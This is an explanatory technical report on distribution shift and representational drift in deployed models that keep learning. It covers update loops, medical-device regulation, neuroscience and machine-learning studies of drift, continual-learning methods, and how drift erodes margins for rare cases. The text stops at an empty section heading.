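# Distribution shift and representational drift in continually learning deployed models

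## Deployed models that keep learning, and the shifts they meet

A continually learning deployed model is a machine-learning model whose operator repeatedly updates its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, on data from its own deployment. Recommendation services run many such models. Hospitals and factories have reasons to want them too, because next year's cases will differ somewhat from last year's. This is called distribution shift, a change in the statistics of the inputs, the correct answers, or the relation between them.

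Updating a model in response to distribution shift also changes how the model encodes its inputs, so the same image can produce different internal activity before and after an update. The cumulative change across updates is called representational drift. It may be harmless, or it may make the model less accurate on rare cases even while overall accuracy holds or improves.

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to triage chest images. The model processes 10,000 cases a month, of which 100 (1%) have a rare disease. For each image, the model outputs a probability of the disease, and images with a probability above a threshold go to the front of the specialists' queue. Once a month, the hospital updates the model on recent cases, starting from the current weights.

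### The update loop

In the first step of the loop, serving, the current checkpoint (the weights saved from the latest update) makes predictions on incoming cases, and the operator logs each input and prediction. The operator then waits for feedback. The time between a prediction and the arrival of the correct answer is called the label delay. A music service gets feedback within minutes, as a play, a skip or a like, while the hospital has to wait for a specialist's reading, a biopsy or a follow-up visit.

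Next the operator selects training examples. The hospital could use only the latest month, everything it has collected, or a mixture. Keeping everything is not always practical. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch that covered 25 product configurations over five years. High-volume manufacturing generates so much sensor data that storing all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible. But older configurations stay in operation, so the model has to remain accurate for machines whose data the firm may no longer have.

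After the selection comes the weight update. In the notation of *Inherit4Rec* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, and leaving out the optimiser's own bookkeeping, it is

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ; Bₜ₊₁),

where θₜ stands for the weights after update t, Bₜ₊₁ for the new batch of examples, and U for the training procedure. In a neural network U is usually a long series of small steps of the form θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). Here L measures the model's error on a few training examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the step size. The plain formula has no term for cases outside the batch.

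The operator then tests the candidate and decides whether to release it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance from the US medical-device regulator, defines test data as data that the algorithm never sees in training. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles testing and release for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system adds each new batch to the training pool, retrains, and tests the candidate on a fixed set of 4,067 patients. It then approves the candidate, approves it conditionally, sends it to clinical review or rejects it. In one round, the candidate's sensitivity, the share of true sepsis cases it caught, was 0.702. This was above the hard minimum of 0.66 but 0.021 below the original model's sensitivity. The system allowed a drop of only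 0.015, so the candidate went to review. A separate alarm monitors the version already in service, which can fail on new data in the same round that its replacement passes.

Retraining and deploying a model takes time. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) includes this delay in a simulation, where the old model keeps making predictions on shifting data from the time an operator triggers a retrain until the new model goes live.

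### Fixed weights, periodic retraining and frequent updates

Some operators train a model once and leave its weights fixed until a new version replaces it. Others retrain periodically and keep the weights fixed in between, which Dasari calls the de facto industrial standard. Retraining often starts on a scheduled date or, as *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) notes, when some measure of drift crosses a preset threshold. Still other operators train more or less continuously and release new weights every few minutes or hours.

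Operators also choose whether to start each update from scratch or from the last checkpoint. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) favours periodic retraining from scratch on the whole enlarged dataset, partly because a heavily regulated industry may struggle to deploy constant changes. Continuing from the last checkpoint usually takes less compute, but the effects of each update, good or bad, carry over to the next.

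Dasari's simulations favor frequent updates, but in a setting where one of their main drawbacks, drift in the model's internal encoding, cannot appear. The study ran 3,933 simulations on one synthetic and two real data streams, network intrusions and loan defaults. When the deployed model took a small training step after every example, no retraining schedule beat having no schedule by a practically significant margin in any of 54 comparisons. When the model stayed frozen between retrains, accuracy after the shift differed by 15 to 55 percentage points depending on the schedule. The model was a linear classifier, which has no internal layers whose encoding could drift. It also received correct answers immediately, whereas the hospital's answers arrive late.

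Frequent updating is routine in recommendation as of late 2026. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender for the streaming service Yandex Music that sends fresh weights to production every 10 minutes. The median time from a listener's action to an updated production model is 45 minutes. According to *TAGR* (2026), the Chinese video company Kuaishou trains its live-stream advertising model continually on small batches and periodically copies the new weights to the servers that handle requests. The advertising system reaches more than 400 million people a day. The recommender in *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) trains daily on that day's user behaviour.

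In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described large language models as largely static once deployed, with a fixed knowledge cutoff. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), developers who keep training these models in production almost always update only part of the network to limit forgetting, the loss of performance on cases the model used to handle well. An exception is the commercial coding model in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which describes adjusting all the model's weights as often as every five hours.

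Legal as well as technical concerns limit updates to deployed medical models. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation. American manufacturers can agree changes with the FDA in advance. Under guidance reissued in August 2025, a company's marketing application sets out the planned modifications and how they will be validated, and the company then needs no new submission for each one. The makers of Fibresolve, a diagnostic system for a scarring lung disease, retrained it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and that the plan called for a check that it did no worse than the old version in patient subgroups.

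Other jurisdictions are stricter. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers in the European Union to sell a static model, and that the change plans under discussion there would cover only changes a company can anticipate. China does not allow a device to keep learning in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A hospital model that relearns every month would therefore be unusual today, although European rules are lighter for systems a hospital builds for its own use.

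### Weights and stored memory

A system can change its behaviour without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, counts updates to the model's parameters, to persistent information outside the model, or to both as continual learning. Chat assistants commonly update information outside the model. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, stores information about a user in a separate database and consults it much as it would an attached file (Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*). Retrieved documents work the same way.

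A memory store can improve a deployed model's performance without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026), from a company that sells agent memory, paired frozen models with a store of rules distilled from earlier episodes. Success rates rose as the store filled, while the versions without it stayed flat. A stored rule changes what the model receives as input, and an operator can delete it, whereas a weight update can change how the model processes every input, including those unrelated to the new data.

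Many products update both their stored data and their model weights, but on different schedules. The industrial recommender in *TGR* (2026) refreshes its stored user records daily and updates the model's weights less often, such as weekly. When a new model version is deployed, the system marks incompatible records as stale and gradually rebuilds them. "Continually learning deployed model" here means only a system whose weights change.

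### Inside the model, and how people score it

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is the input's representation at that layer. The last layer, the output head, turns a representation into scores for the possible answers. In the hospital's model, h = f(x) is the representation of image x that the head receives. The head computes a score w·h + b, where w and b are its own weights, and a final function converts the score into a probability. If training changes f, h can change for any image, including images that the old f and w handled correctly.

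Larger systems divide the work in the same way. In the Yandex recommender, an encoder turns a listener's history into a shared representation, which one module uses to propose tracks and another uses to rank them. Both tasks train the encoder, so an update made for one task also changes the representation the other module receives.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is the most familiar aggregate metric, meaning a single figure computed over all cases. It is a poor measure of how well a model detects a rare disease. A model that never flagged the disease would classify 9,900 of the hospital's 10,000 cases correctly, giving it an accuracy of 99% but a sensitivity of zero. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unflagged, would be 100%.

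AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The hospital's month contains 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs, and AUROC is the fraction ranked in the right order, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it can stay high while decisions at a fixed threshold get much worse. Afdideh and colleagues deliberately corrupted a large batch of training data to test their system. After one update, sensitivity fell from 0.824 to 0.428 and specificity rose from 0.856 to 0.999, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.919 to 0.912. This pattern is consistent with a model that still ranked patients well but whose scores had fallen below the threshold. Because the corruption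 was deliberate, the result doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients whose images it gives a 30% probability of disease will have the disease. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration either, because it depends only on how the model ranks the images, and halving every probability would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking.

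### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an input and y its correct answer. Their joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x) = p(y)p(x|y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. If the hospital begins to take patients from a nearby nursing home, the model receives more images of old lungs, but any particular image is as likely as before to show the disease. Such a shift may be harmless. In a dataset of 590,000 card transactions that Dasari screened, 190 of 428 input features had shifted detectably by the second half, with no consistent loss of performance. Covariate shift does harm when the new inputs are of a kind the model already handled poorly.

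Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, an outbreak might double a rare disease's share of cases from 1% to 2% without changing how patients with the disease look on an image. The distributions of the model's scores for patients with and without the disease stay the same, so its expected AUROC does too, but its calibration gets worse. If a well-calibrated model gave an image a 30% probability of disease before the outbreak, the odds were 0.43 to 1. Doubling the disease's share multiplies those odds by about 2.02, which raises the true probability to 46%, but the model still gives 30% until someone corrects it.

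In concept shift, the relation p(y|x) itself changes. The hospital adopts new diagnostic criteria, and a borderline pattern that specialists used to classify as old scarring now counts as the disease. The same image has a different correct answer. Dasari defines concept drift as any change in p(y|x), which would include the outbreak too, since the 30% became 46%. Separating label shift from concept shift is useful because they have different remedies. Adjusting the probabilities for the new base rate corrects pure label shift, but after a change of criteria the model needs new examples or new labels for old ones.

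Real events usually combine more than one kind of shift. The nursing-home patients may be both older and more often ill, which changes p(x) and p(y) together. A looser term for much of the shift in hospitals is a change in case mix, the proportions of different kinds of case that a model receives in a period.

Shifts also differ in timing. They can be abrupt, as when new criteria take effect overnight; gradual, as when a local population ages over years; or recurring, as when infections fill the queue each winter. Dasari simulated all three patterns as changes in p(y|x). For models frozen between retrains, retraining on a fixed schedule beat retraining on a warning signal by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points in the abrupt and gradual synthetic cases. Retraining on a warning signal did better only when the change recurred.

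Seasonal change is difficult for any model that learns from recent data, because that data may describe conditions that are about to end. For example, the checkpoint that the hospital releases at the end of February has just trained on winter cases but is first used in March, as winter ends.

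## How continued training changes internal representations

The term representational drift comes from neuroscience, where researchers found that the activity of neurons can change over weeks while an animal's behaviour stays the same.

*Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) describes an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues in which mice learned to run through a virtual T-shaped maze, where a visual cue showed which way to turn for a reward. The mice chose correctly more than 90% of the time for weeks. Over the same weeks, the experimenters recorded several hundred neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which mice need for this task. On any one day, different neurons fired at different points along the maze, and together they covered the whole route. Over weeks this pattern reorganised almost completely, although the animals' behaviour did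 not measurably change. Most often a neuron dropped out of the sequence or joined it, and less often it began to respond to a different part of the maze.

Other groups have since found drift in many brain regions and species, but not everywhere. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, list exceptions such as bats on fixed flight routes, whose spatial codes stay very stable. Some measured drift may also have little to do with the code itself. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* attributes part of it to changes in the animals' state, such as arousal and running, which affect many regions at once. Artificial networks avoid this problem because a saved checkpoint normally represents the same input the same way every time, so any difference in how two checkpoints represent that input comes from their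 weights.

Behaviour can stay stable as neural activity changes because a brain region, like a network layer, has many more dimensions than the task requires. Rule and colleagues give the example of two groups of neurons with activity y₁ and y₂, where the rest of the brain uses only the sum y₁ + y₂. If y₁ rises by 3 and y₂ falls by 3, the sum stays the same. Such changes lie in the null space of the readout. In *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022) found this pattern in mice over more than a month, with slow changes in activity orthogonal to the part of the code that distinguishes environments.

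The hospital's model also has a null space. Its score is w·h + b, so h can move at right angles to w without changing the score. If h has 512 numbers, 511 of its 512 independent directions leave the score unchanged, and a random displacement would on average have only 1/512 of its squared length along w. Training may produce a larger share of movement along w, because gradient descent changes weights in order to change scores.

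### Drift, learning and forgetting

Van der Veldt and colleagues distinguish drift from learning and forgetting by its effect on performance. They model the representation hₗ at layer l of a network as a function of the previous layer's representation and a set of weights, plus noise. Drift is a lasting change in hₗ while the inputs and outputs stay the same. A change that improves task performance counts as learning, and one that worsens it counts as forgetting. Drift must also accumulate, so fluctuation around a fixed average counts only as noise.

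Machine-learning researchers often use "representational drift" more loosely than van der Veldt and colleagues do. This report uses the looser sense and refers to the narrower kind that van der Veldt and colleagues define as "behaviour-preserving drift". The broader term is useful for deployed models because an operator can compare representations long before having the correct answers needed to tell whether performance has changed.

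Whether drift preserves behaviour also depends on which cases the operator counts. Suppose an update makes the hospital's model miss 20 more of the 100 cases of a rare disease but removes 20 false alarms among the other 9,900 cases. Accuracy over all 10,000 cases is unchanged, so the drift preserved behaviour by that measure, but the update caused forgetting when measured on the rare disease alone.

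### Learning something new

The most direct cause of drift is that old and new cases share weights. Take a single linear layer, h = Ux, and train it on one new image x′. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, one training step of size η changes U by −ηgx′ᵀ. The representation of an old image x then moves by

Δh(x) = −ηg(x′·x).

The factor x′·x measures how much the two images overlap. If the overlap were zero, the old representation would not change. But chest images all show ribs, a heart and lungs, so a training step that improves the model on a common pneumonia also changes its representation of a rare disease. In a deep network, each layer also receives altered inputs from the layer below, so the changes can build up.

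Van der Veldt and colleagues describe two ways a model might keep performing well on old cases. New learning may stay in the null space of the old representations, which then need no repair. Alternatively, new learning may interfere with those representations, and further training on old cases restores performance without restoring the original representations. This second process, which they call active maintenance, requires old cases to keep appearing in training, and a rare disease may not appear often enough.

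### Noise among equally good solutions

Representations can also drift when a model has nothing new to learn. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) explains why in a small linear network. The network computes ŷ = WUx, where h = Ux is the hidden representation, and trains on one example at a time to reproduce its input. For any rotation Q, replacing W with WQ and U with Q⁻¹U rotates every hidden representation but leaves the output unchanged, because WQQ⁻¹U = WU. The network therefore has a continuous family of equally good solutions.

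Each training example pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. Later steps tend to correct pushes that make the average error worse, but nothing corrects pushes that move the weights along the family of equally good solutions, so these movements add up to a random walk. In this model, the drift per step is proportional to the cube of the step size, η³, so halving the step size cuts the drift per step to an eighth.

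Pashakhanloo and Koulakov mixed one recurring stimulus into a stream of random background stimuli, and the network's representation of the recurring stimulus always drifted more slowly than its representations of the others. If the recurring stimulus makes up half of all examples, their formula for large networks puts its drift rate at about 46% of the background's. In experiments on smell, representations of familiar odours also drifted less than those of unfamiliar ones. The representation of a rare disease might therefore drift faster than that of a common one. The evidence for this is thin, because the network in the study is linear, its data come from a fixed distribution, and its performance stays stable on both kinds of stimulus.

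### How irrelevant input speeds up drift

A chest image contains many details irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the patient's posture, the edge of the table or a label in the corner. A trained model learns to ignore these details, but they can still make its representations drift, according to *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025).

The simplest network in the paper learns to keep the m directions in which its input varies most and to discard the rest. Once it has done so, a single example x changes its weights W by

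ΔW = ηWx∥x⊥ᵀ,

where x∥ is the part of the example that the network keeps and x⊥ is the part that it discards. If either part is zero, the weights don't move. Real examples usually contain both, so the weights keep moving after training has converged, and these small deviations feed the random walk among equally good solutions.

Pashakhanloo derived drift rates for four networks: two that learn by rules modelled on synapses, an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it), and a two-layer network trained on correct answers. The derivations assume that the network is linear and has already reached its best performance, that examples arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and that the step size is small. For the autoencoder, the drift rate is approximately

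D ≈ (η³λ²/32)(p − 1)(n − p).

Here n is the number of input dimensions, p is the size of the compressed layer, and λ is the variance of the input in each of the n − p irrelevant directions. The relevant directions have variance 1, and λ is much smaller. Doubling λ makes the drift four times as fast, and the drift rate is proportional to the number of irrelevant directions.

In the network trained on correct answers, drift has a baseline rate plus a part due to irrelevant input:

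D ≈ (η³γ⁴/16)(k − 1)[k + 2 + (n − k)λ/2],

where k is the number of input directions that affect the answer and γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Suppose that k = 10 and λ = 0.1. With 90 irrelevant directions the bracket equals 16.5, and with 990 it equals 61.5, so the drift is 3.7 times as fast. Without any irrelevant variation the bracket would be 12.

Simulations supported the formulas. In a small nonlinear network with 8 inputs and 10 hidden units, trained to output a position on a ring, more irrelevant noise again made the hidden representations change faster. With images of handwritten digits, drift first rose as the representation layer grew, because the representation had more dimensions in which to rotate. It then fell to zero when the layer became as large as the input and no longer had to discard any information. The theory does not cover large learning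 rates, which can produce more complicated behaviour.

If the result holds for larger models, the representations in the hospital's model would drift even with a constant case mix, and a new scanner with more variable backgrounds could speed up the drift without affecting any diagnosis. Drift on its own would be poor evidence that the patient population has changed.

### Four training methods compared

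The hospital's model has to learn from new cases while keeping what it learned from old ones. This is the stability–plasticity trade-off, where stability is the ability to keep old abilities and plasticity is the remaining ability to learn new ones. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, August 2026) tested how different ways of handling this trade-off affect drift.

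The researchers' first set of experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. They divided 100 classes of photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 20 tasks of five classes each, which the network learned one after another. After each task, they saved a checkpoint and ran the same held-out images from the first task through it as reference inputs, so that checkpoints could be compared. They trained ten networks in each condition and compared four methods.

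Naive sequential training minimises the error on the current task and does nothing to protect earlier ones.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It minimises

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ_q Σ_k F_q,k (θ_k − θ*_q,k)²,

where θ_k is the current value of weight k, θ*_q,k is its value after earlier task q, and F_q,k estimates how important it was for that task. λ now stands for the strength of the penalty, which Si and Qin set at 500,000.

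Learning without forgetting (LwF) constrains the network's outputs rather than its weights. Before each new task, it copies the network and runs the new images through the copy. During training, it penalises the updated network if its scores for the old classes on those images differ from the copy's. The method doesn't need stored images from earlier tasks.

Replay stores some examples from earlier tasks, in this case 300 images per class, and mixes them into training on the new task.

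With naive training, the network learned each new task but rapidly lost the earlier ones. With EWC, the representations barely changed, but the network adapted poorly to later tasks. LwF was intermediate in both retention and representational drift. Replay gave the best overall retention while still allowing the network to learn new tasks. Its representations of the first-task images nevertheless drifted steadily, and checkpoints separated by more tasks had less similar representations. Accuracy on the first task stayed high, so the drift was behaviour-preserving.

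Later layers drifted faster than earlier ones under both replay and LwF. The relations between images changed less than the representations themselves. On a similarity scale where 1 means two checkpoints arrange the reference images in the same way, the last three of ResNet-18's four stages scored about 0.68 to 0.80 under replay after 19 further tasks. Much of the drift therefore resembled a rotation, which moves the points but keeps the distances between them. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports similar drift within single brain regions. ResNet-18's first stage scored only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints, so whether early layers are the most stable depends on the measure.

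The second set of experiments used a recurrent network with 256 hidden units, which processes inputs step by step and carries its internal state forward. It learned 18 tasks borrowed from neuroscience, such as responding towards or away from a stimulus after a delay. Under naive training, accuracy on most earlier tasks fell to near chance. With replay, almost every accuracy stayed at 0.95 or higher, but the network's activity over a whole trial still changed a great deal. The correlation of this activity between checkpoints fell to 0.59 at the largest gap, the 17 tasks between the first checkpoint and the last. The units' average activity was a little more stable, at about 0.63, and the timing of individual units' activity was the least stable, at about 0.43.

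Si and Qin then returned to ResNet-18 with replay and suppressed drift directly. They added a penalty for moving the last two stages' representations of a fixed set of first-task images away from their original values. A stronger penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but it lowered the accuracy that the network reached on new tasks.

The comparison between methods is harder to interpret because Si and Qin did not match the four methods for how well they retained old tasks, how well they learned new ones or how far their weights moved. EWC with a weaker penalty might have drifted more and learned better, so the methods can't be ranked from this result. EWC and LwF also performed too unreliably in the recurrent network to compare them there.

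The tests were easier than deployment in some respects. At evaluation, the ResNet-18 networks were given each image's task label and chose among only five classes. Every task had the same number of classes, and replay stored the same number of images for each class, so no class was rare. Si and Qin also didn't vary the order of the tasks. A hospital's cases arrive without task labels, and some diseases are far more common than others. Replay may protect what a model has learned about a disease much less well when only a handful of its examples are stored.

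### How the output head copes with drift

When a network's representations drift but its performance holds, either the output head has adjusted or the drift has stayed in the head's null space, where it doesn't affect the output. In *Continual learning in artificial neural networks as a computational framework*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2024) trained networks of both kinds on six classification tasks made from images of digits, Japanese characters and clothing. Some networks used Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which let the old output heads change along with the representations. The others kept the old heads fixed and removed any part of each update that would affect those heads' outputs.

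Both groups of networks kept their accuracy on the first task and showed the usual signs of drift, and standard analyses from neuroscience could not reliably distinguish them. In one analysis, Anthes and colleagues trained a new classifier on the representations from one stage of training and tested it on those from other stages. The new classifier did poorly, even in the networks whose own fixed heads still worked. A new classifier may rely on features that the model's own head ignores, so its low accuracy can overstate the harm from drift.

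In a deployed model, the requirements for stability depend on whether the head adapts as its representations change. A head that adapts needs training data that keep it matched to the representations. If the head is fixed, updates to the rest of the model must not change the representations along the directions the head uses.

### Early updates and later directions

Representations also drift more in some directions than others, and early training helps set those directions. *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) studied four image networks pretrained on large datasets. Each network then learned a series of tasks with replay, either five tasks of two classes each or four tasks of ten classes each. After each task, the researchers measured how the representations of the same first-task images had moved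 relative to one another.

Researchers pooled the changes during the second task over six training runs and extracted the main directions of movement, which they call a scaffold. The scaffold has between 8 and 24 dimensions, in representations of 192 to 1,024. In separate runs, later drift lay more along the scaffold than along comparable random sets of directions at every step, in all eight combinations of network and dataset. For the last of the ten-class tasks, they report that between 2.7% and 12.1% of the drift was within the scaffold, depending on the network, so most of the movement was in other directions.

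To test whether early experience causes the preference, Deng and colleagues made two copies of a network after its first task, trained each on a different second task, and then trained both on identical data. Each copy's later drift favoured the scaffold from its own second task over the scaffold from the other copy's. Only the second task differed between the copies, so it must account for this result. The experiment used only one division of the classes for each network and dataset.

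The researchers also penalised movement along the scaffold while the networks learned their final task. For comparison, they penalised movement along random directions strongly enough to remove a similar amount of drift. Accuracy on the new task, averaged over five passes through the data, was 6.5 to 21.6 percentage points lower with the scaffold penalty than with the random one. When the two penalties were equally strong, the gap was smaller, at 0.4 to 8.3 points, and in three of the eight combinations it could have been due to chance. Compared with the drift-matched random penalty, the scaffold penalty improved retention of old tasks in two combinations, reduced it in one and made no clear difference in the other five.

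This suggests that a deployed model's first few updates could influence how it adapts to later ones. These networks learned at most five tasks, so it is unknown whether the influence lasts through years of monthly updates.

### Does drift help a model learn?

Some researchers think that drift is useful in itself. In *Drift to Remember*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that a network that keeps moving among good solutions is less likely to overwrite what it has learned. Their system, DriftNet, uses noise to keep the weights moving, saves copies of them along the way, and groups copies that perform well on the same task. For each new input, it uses the group whose copies agree most closely.

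On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, DriftNet averaged 80.2% accuracy after learning the classes in stages. A baseline that kept a fixed number of recent copies, without selecting among them, averaged 19.2%. On four language tasks with GPT-2, DriftNet averaged 70.4% and the baseline 18.3%.

It is hard to credit drift with most of this gain, because DriftNet keeps the old weights and can answer from a saved copy even when the live network has completely forgotten a task. Du and colleagues also varied the amount of noise. When they used very large training batches, drift fell to about a thousandth of its earlier rate and accuracy dropped from about 84% to 52%. Adding another source of noise raised accuracy to 60%. Drift does seem to help the system, probably by making the saved copies different enough to sort and select. But 52% with hardly any drift is still far above the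 baseline, which suggests that much of the gain comes from saving and selecting copies. Du and colleagues caution that their results don't show that drift plays a similar role in brains.

Van der Veldt and colleagues argue instead that drift is a by-product of learning. A model has to change its weights to learn, and changing shared weights moves old representations. Methods such as replay permit this movement and repair any damage, but they credit the repair rather than the drift with preserving performance. They apply similar reasoning to loss of plasticity, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn after training on many tasks. Known remedies reset some weights or add noise, which would probably increase drift, but the drift need not be what restores the ability to learn.

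Evidence on whether new learning speeds up drift is inconsistent. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite Pashakhanloo's work as suggesting that it does in artificial networks. Pashakhanloo's 2025 paper supports this only indirectly, because its networks learn a single task and it does not consider irrelevant stimuli that appear in a separate context. In mice, by contrast, Elyasaf and colleagues found that visits to new environments slowed the drift of the code for a familiar one.

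The experiments that suppressed drift fit both views. Si and Qin's penalty may have hurt learning because drift is useful, or because it blocked weight changes that new tasks required. They acknowledge both possibilities and add that a different penalty might suppress drift with less harm to learning. Deng and colleagues' results can be explained in the same two ways. Neither study shows that a network learns better when it drifts more than its training requires.

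On present evidence, the by-product view is the simpler explanation because it accounts for the harm done by freezing representations without assuming that drift has a function of its own. A decisive test would vary the amount of drift while holding constant how well the networks retain old tasks, how well they learn new ones and how far their weights move. Si and Qin call for such experiments.

Under either view, keeping all representations fixed is an inefficient way to protect old cases. *Keep Moving* (2023) proposes constraining only part of a network's activity. It separates the part that the readout for an old task uses from a null space that the readout does not use, and finds that only changes in the first part can harm the old task. Restricting changes in the null space reduces plasticity without protecting the old task. Common methods that penalise weight changes do not fully separate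 the two parts, so they limit new learning more than necessary.

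## How changed representations become wrong answers

Drift outside the output head's null space changes a model's scores, but whether it changes the model's answer depends on how close the input already was to getting a different answer. When the head stays fixed, a short calculation gives the exact effect.

### Margins and the direction of drift

Suppose that a model gives each possible answer c the score z_c = u_c·h + b_c, where h is the representation of the input and u_c and b_c are the head's weights and bias for that answer. The model picks the answer with the highest score. If y is the correct answer and c its strongest competitor, the margin is

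m = z_y − z_c = a·h + b_y − b_c, where a = u_y − u_c.

An update that moves the representation from h to h + e, and leaves the head alone, changes the margin to

m′ = m + a·e.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) calls this the margin identity. It holds exactly for drift of any size because the head is linear. The competitor overtakes the correct answer when a·e falls below −m.

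For example, let a = (1, 0) and let the biases be equal, so that the margin is the first coordinate of the representation. A rare case at (0.5, 1) has a margin of 0.5, and a common case at (3, 1) has a margin of 3. Drift of (−1, 0) lowers the margins to −0.5 and 2, so the model now gets the rare case wrong but still gets the common case right. Drift of (0, 5) is five times as long but changes neither answer, because it is at right angles to a. The length of the drift alone therefore doesn't show which of the two updates causes an error.

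With more than two possible answers, a weaker competitor can take the lead after an update, so the calculation has to cover every competitor. The safe distance for c is m/‖a‖, since drift shorter than this cannot make c overtake y, whatever the drift's direction. Drift shorter than the smallest safe distance over all competitors cannot change the answer. In the example, the safe distances are 0.5 and 3.

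The hospital's model compares a single score with a threshold. For a patient with the disease, the margin is the score minus the threshold, and a is w. For a healthy patient, the margin is the threshold minus the score, and a is −w. Drift that lowers everyone's score by the same amount therefore causes missed cases and removes false alarms. Afdideh and colleagues' test with corrupted data showed the same pattern.

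### When rare cases have smaller margins

The example assumes that the rare case starts nearer the decision boundary. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) shows when this should happen. It models two classes as round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, with a linear classifier trained to separate them. When one class has fewer training examples, the boundary ends up closer to that class. On new cases, the average margin is s + t for the common class and s − t for the rare one, where s reflects how well the classifier separates the classes and t reflects how far the imbalance has moved the boundary.

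If s = 1.5 and t = 0.5, in units of the scores' standard deviation, the classifier gets 15.9% of rare cases and 2.3% of common cases wrong. If drift then moves both classes half a unit towards the boundary, the error rate rises by 15 percentage points to 30.9% on rare cases, and by about 4 points to 6.7% on common ones.

Lyu and colleagues found the same disadvantage for the smaller class in gene-activity data, photographs and film reviews, where that class made up 2% to 20% of the training examples. The disadvantage is hard to see in the training data because, with so many dimensions, the classifier could separate the training examples perfectly and push even the hard-to-classify ones out to a common minimum margin. An operator would need to measure margins on held-out cases to detect it.

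Their theory also gives conditions under which the assumption fails. If the signal is strong enough, as with a disease that looks unlike anything else, both error rates approach zero without any correction. Training can also enforce a larger margin for the rare class, which makes the two error rates equal at the best setting. "Rare" here means rare in the training data, so a disease that affects 1% of patients but makes up half of every training batch would not be at the same disadvantage.

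Evidence from deep networks mostly agrees, though much of it is indirect. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, trained an image network on ImageNet-LT, a set of photographs in which some classes have far more examples than others. For the rarest classes, the network's accuracy on test images was nearly half its accuracy on training images, while for the most common classes it was high on both. Small margins would produce this gap, but Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy rather than margins. *MARVEL* (2026), a paper on similar datasets, attributes the poor performance on rare classes partly to boundaries that lie too close to their examples.

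Two studies of model compression examined how far different groups lie from the decision boundary. *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference* (2024) simplified networks' activation functions and found that majority groups tended to lie farther from the boundary than minority groups and to have higher accuracy. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) deleted weights and traced the unequal harm to distance from the boundary and to differences in the size of the groups' gradients. Compression differs from continued training, but both change a network that has already learned its task.

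In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) followed individual margins during continued training. They taught new facts to language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tracked 64 facts that each model already knew. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. After one reference run, they repeated the training from the same starting point, usually 32 times, with the data in different orders. In the reference runs, 61 facts stayed correct but came within 0.01 of a zero margin. The models forgot 59 of them in at least one repeat.

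Su and Zhang measured each fact's margin, or distance from the boundary, and also how much its response to small weight changes varied during the reference run. In the 1,436 cases where the margin was larger than this variation, the models never forgot the fact. Forgetting became more common as the variation grew relative to the margin. A rare case with a moderate margin could therefore still be at risk if training affects it unpredictably.

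Forgetting was hard to forecast from margins. Su and Zhang could predict how a small, deliberate weight change would alter the margins, with correlations of at least 0.97 at their lowest learning rate, but five predictions about forgetting over a whole run failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as any they had checked the method on. The number of forgetting events in that model ranged from 0 to 233 when only the random seed changed. The margin identity gives the effect of a drift that has already happened, but it does not predict the next drift.

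### How a change spreads through the layers

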